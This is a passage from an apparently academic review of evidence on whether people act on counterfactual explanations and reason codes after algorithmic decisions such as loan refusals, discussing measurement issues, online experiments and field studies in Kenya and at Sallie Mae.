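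For most purposes, the 4 points are more useful than the 0.5. A regulator deciding whether to require explanations needs to know what happens when lenders send them, including to people who ignore them, and the 4 points measure that with few assumptions. The ratio is closer to what an applicant wants to know before she starts saving, but it applies only to people whom this explanation led to act, and she may not be one of them. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) traces the distinction between the two measures to clinical trials, where statisticians separated the effect of a programme from the effect of the treatment people actually received.

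### Comparing data sources

Surveys are the only practical way to measure understanding and intention, and they can also pick up pay rises and loans from other lenders. But people can misreport whether they made the change. Suppose that in the hypothetical trial, 90% of people who made the change report making it, as do 20% of those who didn't. Reported uptake is then 41% with the explanation and about 35% without it. Both reported rates are too high, but excess uptake falls from 8 points to 5.6, which raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.71. Jiang and Ding proved that errors of this kind in the treatment push the ratio away from zero, while errors in the outcome push it towards zero.

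This assumes that both groups misreport equally. People who have received a specific recommendation may be more likely to say they followed it. If 30% of the people in the explanation group who made no change falsely said they had, excess uptake would appear to be 12.6 points, and the ratio would fall to 0.32.

Surveys can also have low response rates. In Homonoff and colleagues' study, the lender surveyed more than 400,000 borrowers and got 3,511 responses, from people with somewhat higher credit scores than the rest. Respondents and non-respondents were almost equally likely to have been assigned the emails, which suggests that comparisons between the email and no-email groups were still fair, even if the respondents weren't typical of all the borrowers surveyed.

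Questions about hypothetical changes are less reliable still. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) paid people in Kenya to change how they used their phones, and used what people did to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Among seven behaviours, the hardest to change was about a hundred times as hard as the easiest. Answers to hypothetical questions implied that it was only about one and a half times as hard.

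App logs record behaviour as it happens, but the logs have gaps. Some of Björkegren and colleagues' participants did not upload their data or opt in to a given week's task, even after text messages and phone calls, and the analysis covers only the weeks when a participant did both. In a trial of explanations, users who were making progress might open the app more often than those who had given up. An analysis limited to active users would then overstate uptake, and also excess uptake if the explanation kept successful users active.

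Credit bureau files avoid most of these gaps because they cover people who ignore the letter, delete the app or borrow elsewhere. Roll and Moulton linked more than 6,000 counselling clients to quarterly credit reports for 18 months and worked with Experian to find a comparison group with similar credit histories. Such matching can account for recovery from a low point if the comparison group was at a similar low, but it can't ensure that the two groups were equally motivated, since only one had sought help. Bureau files also record balances and limits separately, so researchers can distinguish an applicant who repaid $3,500 from one who persuaded her card companies to raise her limits. The files don't show whether an applicant understood the explanation, and quarterly files can miss a balance that falls and rises again between reports.

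Reapplications show the lender's actual decision and the applicant's current income. In a trial, though, the explanation may change who reapplies, so comparing only the reapplicants in the two groups isn't enough. The lender should keep all 1,500 people in each group's denominator and count those who never return as not approved by that lender. Bureau records of new accounts can then show how many got credit elsewhere.

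Linking the lender's letters to credit bureau files would be most informative if the lender assigned explanations at random and researchers surveyed a smaller sample of recipients about whether they understood the explanations and intended to act on them.

### When declining is reasonable

All these measures assign a zero to someone who reads the recommendation, thinks about it and decides against it. That is correct as a measure of uptake, but it isn't necessarily a failure by her or by the explanation. Whether the change is worth making depends roughly on whether

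q × B + S > C

where q is her chance of approval if she makes the change, B is what the loan is worth to her, S is any other benefit, such as interest saved on her cards, and C is what the change costs her in money and effort. Suppose B is $600, S is $300 and C is $800. If approval is certain, the benefits come to $900 and she should go ahead. If she has a 70% chance, they come to $720 and she shouldn't. She may have good reason for doubt, since *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) warns that recommendations can promise rewards falsely when the threshold for approval may move. She may also no longer want the loan, have found another lender, or know that the change would harm some other part of her life.

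Full uptake isn't always the best outcome, even when the advice is sound. In the pension experiment, two AI models produced different recommendations from the same information, and each participant received one of them. One recommendation had an expected return about 3 percentage points higher but much more risk. A cautious person who received the riskier portfolio and moved only halfway toward it may have chosen well.

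But people can also decline for bad reasons. In the same experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. Those who mistakenly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for the others. Choi and colleagues asked about this after participants had made their final choice, so some may have formed the belief to justify that choice.

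A study can separate informed refusals from mistaken ones by asking people why they are declining before they know the outcome, and by checking their answers where possible. "I can't find $3,500" and "I've borrowed from my credit union" are good reasons to decline if true, but "my utilisation is already below 25%" is a mistake if the person's utilisation is 60%. People who declined for good reasons should stay in the calculation of excess uptake. The control group had no recommendation to decline, so removing decliners from the other group would make the two groups incomparable. Researchers can report the share of informed refusals beside the uptake rate and judge the explanation on both.

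## Experiments in which people carry out the changes in a task

Finding out whether refused borrowers pay down their credit cards takes a year or more. Researchers can get a partial answer in an afternoon by inventing a task in which people make the change with a few clicks and a model scores the result. Such a task is more demanding than a survey because people have to use the explanation to decide what to change, and their decision can fail.

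### Choosing courses for rejected students

For *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked online participants to play career counsellors. Each student they advised had applied for an internship with a CV that rated four skills from zero to five stars, and a model had rejected the application. The participant read an explanation, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, each of which added one star.

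Participants' goals were for the new application to succeed and for the student to be ready to reapply as soon as possible, because she was short of money and might be evicted. The model's data included the stars but not the timetable or the rent. Barocas and colleagues had objected that explanations leave out circumstances outside the model's data, and this design lets researchers measure that problem.

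The feedback was either a counterfactual, which showed the nearest CV that the model would have accepted, or reason codes, the ranked lists that American lenders use. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order but gave no star targets. For every student, seven combinations of courses would win the internship. Some timetables let the student finish any of the seven in two semesters, but with others only one combination took two semesters, and the counterfactual recommended a different one that took three. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful two-semester plan, 1 cent for a successful three-semester plan, and nothing for a plan that failed.

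Upadhyay and colleagues found almost the same acceptance rates with counterfactuals (78.5%) and reason codes (77.2%) among the 100 people they analysed, although they had expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted. When the timetable fitted the advice, successful plans were slightly quicker with counterfactuals, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08 with reason codes. When the timetable conflicted with the advice, successful plans were slower with counterfactuals, averaging 2.90 semesters against 2.47. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so these last averages mean that about 90% of the successful counterfactual plans took three, compared with 47% of the reason-code plans.

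These averages leave out plans that failed, so an explanation that encouraged reckless shortcuts could appear to produce quick plans. That doesn't explain the result here, because acceptance rates did not differ significantly between explanations under either kind of timetable. If acceptance was about 78% throughout, participants facing a conflicting timetable found a plan that was both quick and successful for roughly 8% of students when given counterfactuals and 41% when given reason codes.

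### Why participants missed the faster route

The model gave each star a weight of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2, depending on the skill. Suppose a student is 2.1 points short. A counterfactual might recommend two courses in the top skill and one in the second (1.6 + 0.5). But if the college teaches the top skill only in spring and summer, she can't finish those until summer. She could also get 2.1 points by spring with one course in the top skill, two in the second and one in the third (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3). The counterfactual doesn't show that the second skill can stand in for the first. A ranked list does, though it doesn't show how much of one replaces the other.

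Participants' accounts of their last choice fit this explanation. Most people given a counterfactual said they followed it closely, while a minority said they put speed first and changed part of the plan. Most people given reason codes started with the top skill and moved down the list if the college taught it too late. "Time here was more important than the elective," one wrote. People given reason codes mentioned timing more often, even though everyone had received the same instructions, answered a question about the two goals before starting, and practised on conflicting timetables.

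It made sense to follow the counterfactual, because an exact copy always succeeded, while a shortcut might fail. Going by the bonuses, a shortcut was worth trying if it had more than a one-in-five chance of success, but a counsellor who worried about a second rejection might reasonably prefer the certain route. The 21.5% of counterfactual plans that failed must therefore have departed from the recommendation, even though it was on the screen and carrying it out meant clicking on only three or four courses. Some were presumably failed shortcuts and others plain mistakes.

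When participants saw the two formats side by side at the end, 74% preferred counterfactuals, often because they liked having exact numbers. Counterfactuals had led to slower plans, so a designer who wanted faster plans could not have relied on stated preferences.

### Bar charts and second counterfactuals

Upadhyay and colleagues then looked for something better than reason codes. They first tried a bar chart that showed the order of the skills and how much each one mattered. In a further experiment, they showed two counterfactuals side by side. In the table, the figure for reason codes comes second in each pair.

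| Compared with reason codes | People analysed | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts | Preferred it to reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

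The bar chart did not significantly improve acceptance, and it led to slightly slower plans when the timetable conflicted. The long top bar seems to have drawn people towards the skill that the college taught late. One participant said that astronomy "is almost double the importance of the others so I took 2". The slowdown was clear only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking, perhaps because they studied the bars more carefully.

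Showing participants two counterfactuals raised acceptance by almost 16 percentage points. When only one of the two fitted the timetable, participants mostly spotted the quicker one, and their plans took 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for participants given reason codes. When neither fitted, those shown counterfactuals usually followed one of the two anyway. One participant felt that "no matter what Harper would be risking coming close to being evicted", although a two-semester plan existed.

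When neither of two counterfactuals fits, whether they are better than reason codes depends on how much a late internship is worth. At the overall acceptance rates, 100 students advised with two counterfactuals would get about 4 early internships and 84 late ones, while 100 given reason codes would get about 46 early and 26 late. The counterfactuals therefore lead to 42 fewer early internships and 58 more late ones, which is better overall if a late internship is worth more than about 72% of an early one. The bonus for a late internship was only 20% of the bonus for an early one. That ratio may be fair for a student about to lose her flat, but many refused loan applicants would rather be sure of a loan next year than have a smaller chance of one in six months.

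This was also a hard test for a pair of counterfactuals, because the researchers deliberately chose a second one that was slow too. In the original experiment's conflicting timetables, one of the six other winning combinations was fast, so a random second choice would have been the fast one a sixth of the time. A lender that picked counterfactuals to be as different as possible might do better than random choice.

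### Would refused applicants do the same?

Participants were choosing for a student in a story, whose home depended on the plan, while their own pay differed by 4 cents between a quick plan and a slow one. People whose own housing was at stake would probably study the timetable more carefully, so real applicants may be less inclined to follow a counterfactual when a better option exists. On the other hand, the task had only one complication, shown on the screen next to the advice. Someone planning around childcare, a lease and an uncertain job has more to weigh, and may be glad to have one clear instruction.

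Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their data were artificial and that nobody in the study had been rejected. They argue that the negative result still matters because it proves that counterfactuals can fail in this way, and real life contains more circumstances that a model doesn't account for. This is convincing, but we can't tell from one example how common such failures are. The gap between 2.90 and 2.47 semesters depends on timetables that the researchers built to conflict with the advice.

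The task also made reason codes more useful than they are in a lender's letter. It ranked skills by their weight in the model, so an extra course always counted most for the skill at the top of the list. The methods in the CFPB's commentary rank factors by how far the applicant fell behind other people, which may not identify the most effective change. Participants also had little to decide about how much to do, because no student could succeed with fewer than three courses and nobody could choose more than four. A participant who used all four credits near the top of the list therefore had a good chance. A borrower whose letter lists "credit utilisation" isn't told whether to repay $500 or $3,500.

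The basic problem does carry over to lending. Suppose the invented lender tells its applicant to cut her utilisation by 35 points, and she knows that an $8,000 pay rise is coming. With the rise, a cut of 25 points would be enough, and she would have to repay $1,000 less. She could not learn from a single counterfactual about utilisation that the rise matters. She could learn that from reason codes that listed both utilisation and income, but not that 25 points would now be enough. For that, she would need a second counterfactual that combined the two changes, or a way to enter her new income and see the result.

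A stronger test would have participants plan for themselves and do some work for each change, such as ten minutes of a dull task for every course they chose. If they still took the longer route, indifference to a fictional student would be a less plausible explanation.

### Learning what to feed an alien

Counterfactuals look much better when compared with no explanation than with reason codes, which also tell people something about the model. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, used an online game in which players look after a pack of creatures called shubs. Players start with 20 shubs and, in each of 12 rounds, choose a diet of up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model predicts how the pack will respond, and the pack grows or shrinks by up to ten shubs. After every second round, all players see their last two choices and the results, and one group also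 sees, for each choice, a slightly different diet that would have worked better.

The game's rule is hard to find by trial and error. The pack does better with more of one plant, up to five leaves, but only if the player also includes one or two leaves of a second plant and, in the harder version, at least four of a third. A random diet meets the conditions on the second and third plants about 12% of the time. Of the 39 people analysed in the harder version, the 19 who were given no counterfactuals all finished with two shubs, the lowest number the game allows. Those who were given counterfactuals were significantly ahead from the ninth round.

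In the easier version, without the condition on the third plant, about 29% of random diets qualify. Some of the 21 players without counterfactuals now managed to grow their packs, but the 22 players with counterfactuals were ahead from the fifth round on. Afterwards, Kuhl and colleagues asked players of both versions which plants had mattered. In the harder version, players with counterfactuals were better at identifying the relevant plants. In the easier one, the two groups did about equally well, despite the large difference in their scores.

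So people can act successfully on a counterfactual without learning much more about the model than people who never saw one. A player can enter the suggested diet in the next round and do better. This helps an applicant who wants a loan and has no interest in how the lender's model works, as long as the suggestion suits her. When it doesn't, as in the internship task, she needs to understand the model, which copying a suggestion doesn't require.

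#### Better, worse or both

A counterfactual can also describe a change that would have made things worse. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, used the easier game to compare four groups, with 158 players in the analysis. One group saw changes that would have made things better, another saw changes that would have made things worse, a third saw one of each, and the last saw no counterfactuals.

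Players who learned what would have been better did best, moving ahead of the group without counterfactuals from the fourth round and ahead of both other groups by the eighth. Players who got one counterfactual of each kind, better and worse, did better than those without counterfactuals in the last five rounds. Learning only what would have been worse made no detectable difference to the score. The groups rated the quality of their feedback about equally, so people's opinions again did not match their performance.

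This supports the usual form of advice to refused applicants, which describes a case in which they would be approved. Warnings may still be useful. An applicant considering a job change might benefit from knowing that losing her six years of employment would count against her, but the game gave players nothing similar to protect. Kuhl and colleagues also point out that feeding aliens badly has few personal consequences, so players may have felt too little regret for the warnings to motivate them.

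#### Which counterfactual the software picks

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game to compare two methods of computing counterfactuals, DiCE and UFCE. Players had to find a healthy diet on each of three planets, and every leaf used up part of a limited budget. Both methods let players set the range of leaves they were willing to use. DiCE searches for a varied set of nearby counterfactuals. UFCE, which Suffian had helped develop, searches for the nearest workable change to one, two or three inputs within the player's limits. After an unsuccessful attempt, players in the DiCE and UFCE groups could press a help button to get a suggestion, while a control group had no such button.

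The researchers recruited 101 people and analysed data from 70. Both groups given counterfactuals scored significantly higher than the control group. UFCE players scored higher than DiCE players and rated their suggestions as more actionable (3.85 out of 5, against 3.39). DiCE players more often used their budget to change the two plants that had no effect on the creature's health.

The advantage over the control group could come partly from having any help at all. The comparison between the methods is less secure than it looks from the statistics, because the researchers excluded 10 of the 36 DiCE players who had finished but only 3 of the 23 UFCE players, mostly for failing an attention check. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it matters for lending because an applicant who spends money on a change that makes no difference has less left for one that would. Even if two lenders gave correct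 counterfactuals from the same model, one lender's customers could waste more effort than the other's.

### Ranges instead of single targets

Players in the games learn at once whether a diet worked, but a borrower has to judge for herself whether she has done enough to reapply. A single target doesn't help her much if she ends up near it rather than exactly on it. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), tests whether a range would help. The study showed 252 people explanations of loan refusals by a model trained on realistic application data. Half saw single values, such as an income of $854, and the others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The model would always approve an application that fell inside all the ranges.

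Participants answered 12 questions of three kinds. They picked the change most likely to win approval, predicted the decision on a new application, and said which detail of an approved application would lead to a refusal if it changed slightly. Nobody carried out a change, but a person doing so would have to make these judgements. Participants given ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, and those given single values averaged 5.46.

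Participants' written answers help explain the difference. Of the 125 people given single values, 45 judged a new application by how close it was to the target. Closeness is an unreliable guide. For example, the invented lender's applicant has a target utilisation of 25%, and the lender would refuse her at 27% but approve her at 10%, which is much further from the target. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 checked whether each value fell inside its range, and only 14 judged by distance.

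The size of the advantage is partly due to the test's design. A range contains more information than a single value, and some of the questions could not be answered confidently from a single value. The result is therefore better evidence that people used the extra information successfully than that they understood the same information better. For a lender with simple rules, adding a few words such as "25% or lower" might achieve most of the gain. The model in this study was less predictable, and the suggested changes sometimes included borrowing more or earning less. In their comments, 69 participants were puzzled about why the suggested values would lead to approval.

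The layout of an explanation mattered less than its content. VanNostrand and colleagues presented both kinds of explanation as tables, sentences or number lines, and found no significant difference between the layouts in the number of correct answers. But people using number lines finished the questions in about six minutes, compared with about eight for those reading sentences.

### Effort, money and waiting

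In these experiments, most attentive people could use a counterfactual to choose a better action. So if few people who are refused a loan make a recommended change, being unable to follow a simple counterfactual is probably not the only reason. But the tasks gave participants several things that people refused a loan have to find for themselves.

These experiments don't test whether people intend to act on an explanation. Participants had agreed to get the student hired or make the pack grow, and they earned money or points for trying. They couldn't decide that the internship wasn't worth having, whereas a borrower can decide, sometimes rightly, that a loan isn't worth taking.

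Participants also didn't have to use their own resources to make the changes. The internship task limited students to four courses but didn't charge participants for choosing them. Suffian and colleagues put a price on every leaf, which at least forced players to choose between changes. But players had no other use for the game budget, whereas a borrower who spends savings on a change may have to do without something else.

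Time may be the largest omission from these experiments. In the Alien Zoo, the new pack appeared within three seconds, and players had 12 attempts in a session of about a quarter of an hour. The loan applicant may need more than a year for a single attempt. She can't try a repayment, see the result and adjust it in the next round, so the games' evidence on learning from repeated feedback barely applies to her. Participants also started and completed each change with one click, so none of them had to keep to a plan after the novelty had worn off.

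The experiments also exclude many of the people who would lower uptake in the real world. Across their three experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues excluded 71 of the 373 people who finished (19%) for failing an attention check. This makes sense for comparing how people respond to explanations they have read, but a lender measuring uptake would also have to count people who don't read them carefully.

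## Field evidence that people change what a model measures

A search of one preprint archive found no study that gave counterfactual explanations to people facing a real decision and recorded what they did next. Such a study may exist elsewhere, perhaps unpublished at a lender. The closest evidence comes from field studies that paid people to change, reminded them to look at a score, or told them what counted against them without giving a target.

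*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) surveyed judges about the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges ruled on invented defendants based on a sample of 500 real cases from a county in Iowa. They then read how different facts would have changed the tool's recommendation, and could revise their decisions. Because the explanations went to judges, the study did not test whether defendants would act on them.

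*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) simulates people who respond to explanations about themselves. When the researchers chose explanations to encourage improvement, many simulated people in a lending dataset improved their outcomes, but most in a credit dataset did not. Such a simulation needs a figure for how hard each input is to change. The researchers tried several values of their own, whereas the Kenyan phone experiment mentioned earlier measured this difficulty by paying people.

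### Paying people to use their phones differently

Around the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital credit loan. The lender's app records how an applicant uses her phone, and a model turns that record into a credit score. Borrowers don't see how the model calculates the score, but some act on their guesses about it. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for larger digital loans was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile money accounts. One fraudster spent months testing a lender's model with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

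Björkegren and colleagues built an app that collected the same kind of data, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people in cash each week. The average weekly payment was similar in size to a typical digital loan, about $4.80.

In the first stage, the app offered each participant a payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. It chose the behaviour and the amount at random. In some weeks it deducted money for each action instead, and in others it paid a flat amount with no conditions.

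To turn the responses into costs, the researchers assumed that everyone has a natural level of each behaviour, x₀, and that departing from it gets harder with distance:

cost = ½ × c × (x − x₀)²

If the app pays β cents per action, a person does more until the next action costs her as much as it pays. That happens at

x = x₀ + β ÷ c

If a payment of 1 cent per text leads to 29 extra texts a week, c is 1 ÷ 29, or about 0.035. The payments had to be random, because if the app had offered the most money to people who were about to text more anyway, texting would have looked easier to change than it is.

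| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Each second of average call length | 3.1 million | practically none |

This order makes sense because a person can easily send a text whenever she likes, while a longer average call needs the cooperation of everyone she talks to. Receiving texts is nearly as easy as sending them, presumably because friends reply. The enormous figure for call length means only that there was little or no measurable response. It is so large partly because the estimation method pushes weak responses towards zero.

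The evidence that people responded at all is stronger than the evidence on any one behaviour. Before applying the model, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that each cent produced 24.5 extra texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1. None of the five behaviours they report in detail changed by a statistically significant amount on its own, but the responses taken together were significant (p < 0.001).

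Participants also seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards, though few weeks involved deductions. This may matter for credit, where the advice is often to owe less or apply for fewer cards.

Changing one behaviour can change another, as the causal approach to recourse assumes. Each cent paid for missed incoming calls also led to about four more texts sent, perhaps because people were asking friends to ring them. But only 5.4% of the side effects the researchers estimated were statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. They set these effects to zero in their model.

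### Showing people the formula

In the last eight weeks, the app offered a different kind of challenge. A participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted from her phone use that she had a high income or another characteristic, such as high intelligence. Some participants, chosen at random, knew only the goal. Others also saw the payment formula. For income, it could be 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. They had sliders that showed the payment for different numbers of calls and texts.

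The formula gives people more information than a counterfactual explanation does, since they can use the sliders to find as many counterfactuals as they like. But the payment has no threshold at which a participant has done enough, because each extra call earns a little more.

One version of the income formula rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. Compared with weeks when the app asked for nothing, participants who knew only the goal made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes was statistically significant, but the pattern was similar across all the challenges. When participants saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction that earned money, compared with 38% when they didn't.

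This is the best field evidence here that information about a model changes what people do. Both groups had the same reason to change and the same week to do it, but only the informed group tended to change in the right direction. A refused applicant who knows only that she should look "creditworthy" might guess as badly as the uninformed group. No group in the experiment saw a list of the relevant behaviours without the numbers, so we can't tell how much of the benefit would have come from reason codes alone.

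#### What disclosure did to accuracy

To test lenders' fear that applicants will game a disclosed formula, Björkegren and colleagues compared what the app paid each person with what it would have paid based on her actual income or other characteristic. They also tested a formula adjusted to withstand disclosure. It uses the estimates of c to predict how far people will change each behaviour, and generally gives less weight to those that are easy to change. For income, the adjustment cut the penalty for sending a text from 0.40 to 0.11 cents.

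The typical error below is the root mean squared error, which weights large errors more heavily. The last two columns come from a check in the appendix to Björkegren and colleagues' paper that excludes people the app had previously paid to change one of the behaviours in the formula.

| Typical error in payment | Secret, everyone | Disclosed, everyone | Secret, no earlier practice | Disclosed, no earlier practice |
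|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 | $5.12 | $4.68 |
| Adjusted formula | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.41 | $4.11 |

Compared with keeping the standard formula secret, disclosing it increased error by 23%, while switching to the adjusted formula and disclosing that increased error by only 9.3%.

Disclosing the formula does damage mainly because people respond unevenly. Someone at the 90th percentile of adaptability found it about twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th, so the researchers couldn't correct for disclosure by subtracting the same number of calls from everyone. Once people know the formula, a high number of calls may mean that someone has a high income or just that she finds it easy to make more calls.

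Among people without earlier practice, the standard formula did no worse when it was disclosed, which weakens the 23% result. It doesn't refute that result, because the error for the secret formula in this group is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45. The researchers also favoured challenges in which the standard and adjusted formulas differed, which they acknowledge tends to select formulas that are more sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, disclosure increased the standard formula's error by less than 4%. The evidence for the adjusted formula's advantage under disclosure is stronger, since the advantage appears both with and without the practised participants.

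#### Who is in the analysis

Björkegren and colleagues analysed only the weeks in which a participant opted in and uploaded her data, which could bias the results. Opting in is the smaller problem, because participants had to do it before they saw that week's challenge and so couldn't skip the ones they disliked. Uploading is the larger problem because it happened afterwards. The app tried to upload the data automatically, but many participants had unreliable internet connections and had to make sure that it worked. Someone who had ignored the challenge had less to gain from checking, so the participants who remained in the analysis could look more responsive than the whole group was. Everyone who uploaded earned a base payment, which should have reduced this bias.

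The sample also consists of people willing to let an app monitor their phones for money. In the first week of January 2020, 970 of them were still active.

#### How far this carries over to a refused borrower

The main difference is that participants earned money for each action within days, even if they changed only a little, while the loan applicant gets nothing from the lender until her utilisation reaches 25%. But the participants' rewards for each action were tiny. Under the formula quoted above, ten extra calls earned 5 cents, while a loan may be worth hundreds of dollars to someone who needs it.

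The changes were also all gaming, since making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income and sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Paying down a credit card at least reduces the applicant's debt, so a lender has less reason to worry about disclosing that target. But it takes money and months of effort, while changing a week's phone use takes neither. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will change what a model measures when doing so is easy, but it provides little evidence of how many will make a change that takes a lot of money or effort.

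### Emails about a credit score

The experiment by Homonoff and colleagues is closer to lending because it used real borrowers and their credit files. In June 2015, Sallie Mae, an American student loan company, began showing customers their FICO credit scores on its website. The researchers followed 406,994 borrowers. The company chose about 90% of them at random to receive quarterly emails saying that an updated score was available. The rest received no emails but could still find their scores on the website.

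A borrower who logged in saw her score, a dial showing the possible range, and two reason codes, such as "Number of accounts with delinquency" and "Proportion of loan balances to loan amounts is too high". The page did not tell her what proportion would be low enough or how many points she would gain by reaching it. About 30% of borrowers received a code that did not directly suggest an action, such as "Length of time accounts have been established".

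By the end of the first year, 12.4% of the control group had viewed the page, and the emails raised this share by 8.1 percentage points. After two years, 19.2% of the control group had viewed it and the increase was 12.4 points, so most people who received the emails still had not viewed the page.

The credit files cover accounts with other lenders as well as Sallie Mae. The main effects after one year were:

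| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at least 30 days late in the past six months | 17.5% | −0.73 points |
| FICO score | 676 | +0.67 |
| Score of at least 620 | 82.2% | +0.42 points |
| Credit utilisation, among people with cards | 39.5% | +0.05 points (not significant) |

The emails cut late payments by about 4% of the control rate, a real benefit for a few messages that cost almost nothing to send, but the fall is very small in absolute terms. The emails also moved about one borrower in 240 above a credit score of 620, a common minimum for American mortgages. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial with two equal groups would need about 42,000 people in each to detect the effect on late payments.

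The lack of any effect on utilisation is more discouraging for advice like our applicant's. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of 0.4, so the emails didn't lead borrowers as a whole to pay down their cards by a useful amount. This may be because someone who has the money can avoid a late payment by setting up an automatic transfer, while reducing a card balance means finding money month after month. But most borrowers had no particular reason to reduce their utilisation, and the page gave them no target for it.

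#### From emails to viewing the page

The effects above are averages over everyone who received the emails, including those who deleted them. Dividing these effects by the increase in page viewing, as in the earlier ratio estimate, implies that people who viewed the page because of the emails became 9.0 percentage points less likely to have a late payment, and that their scores rose by 8.2 points. This would mean that viewing a web page once roughly halved late payments, which is hard to believe.

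An email from a loan company may remind someone that a payment is due, even if she never logs in. Homonoff and colleagues found no sign of such effects. Adding a passage about the financial consequences of a low score, or about other borrowers' efforts, made no difference to late payments. But every version came from the lender, so comparing them can't rule out that they all worked as reminders. If the emails cut late payments by 0.1 points among the 92% whose viewing they didn't change, that would account for more than 1 of the 9 points.

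To test whether repeated emails mattered, the company stopped sending them to 37,393 borrowers after three quarters. A year later, these borrowers' late payments and scores did not differ significantly from those of borrowers still receiving emails. This would fit the emails having prompted a single lasting step, such as signing up for automatic payment. However, the improvements among borrowers whose emails had stopped were by then too small to distinguish from zero, so the effect may have been fading. Even with continued emails, the effect on late payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, though the gain in scores lasted better.

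#### Whether the reason codes mattered

At the start of the experiment, 34% of borrowers had a reason code about late payments, so paying on time was close to a recommended change for them. The emails reduced late payments by about 1.1 percentage points in this group and by 0.55 points among everyone else. The 1.1-point reduction is the closest the experiment comes to measuring excess uptake.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the code doubled the response. The groups also differed from the start, because people with a late-payment code had missed more payments and had more room to improve. To isolate the effect of the codes, the company would have had to choose at random which borrowers saw them.

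The survey results suggest that most people already knew what to do. In the control group, 98% knew that paying bills on time was good for their credit, and 81% knew that a low card balance was. The emails didn't change these figures, but they raised the share of people who could place their own score in the right range from 51.5% to about 59%. Slightly less than half of this gain came from fewer people overestimating their scores, and the rest from more people saying that they knew their score. Homonoff and colleagues suggest that correcting overestimates may have prompted some of the change in behaviour. A counterfactual explanation might have a similar effect, since it shows an applicant how far she is from approval. But she already learns from the refusal letter that her credit is worse than she hoped, so the explanation might add less.

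#### Who responded

Late payments fell most among people with starting scores between 600 and 638, the second-lowest tenth. Their rate fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for the other nine tenths. People in the lowest tenth also had many late payments but responded much less. Two thirds of their overdue accounts were at least 90 days behind, compared with one third in the group above, so many of these people probably couldn't catch up just by paying more attention. A result from one group out of ten may not be reliable, but it is what we would expect if information helps mainly those who can afford to act on it.

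This group probably resembles refused applicants more closely than the average borrower in the experiment does. Still, no lender had just refused them a loan. Their average age was 25, and more than half were still in school. An applicant who wants to try again for a particular loan has a stronger reason to act than someone who receives a routine email, but she may also have less money to do it with.

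### People who volunteer for credit education

PERC, an American research organisation, studied credit education among consumers who chose to take part. Like the credit counselling clients described earlier, many of them might have improved without the lessons. The Sallie Mae experiment avoids this problem because the company chose at random who received the emails.

The same experiment also shows how much volunteers can differ from other people. Homonoff and colleagues report that borrowers who answered the company's survey had started with an average score of 696, compared with 676 for those who didn't. That 20-point gap is about 30 times the effect of the emails, even though volunteering meant only filling in a questionnaire. Comparing how much each group improves accounts for the gap in starting scores, but not for a difference in motivation. A lender that offered counterfactual explanations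 only to applicants who asked for them would have the same difficulty judging whether the explanations worked.

### Text reminders

An average improvement can also come from only some of the people in a study. In *Misjudge the Nudge?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Bracha and Meier (2019) tested text messages that reminded people to pay their bills on time and told them about the consequences of a low credit score. According to Homonoff and colleagues, only people with the lowest starting scores benefited.

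Homonoff's team also cite the experiment as evidence that delayed, and so possibly inaccurate, information about creditworthiness can have unintended consequences. A counterfactual explanation has a similar weakness if the lender computes it from last quarter's balances. If the applicant has since repaid $1,000 or borrowed $1,000 more, the change she needs to make will be different.

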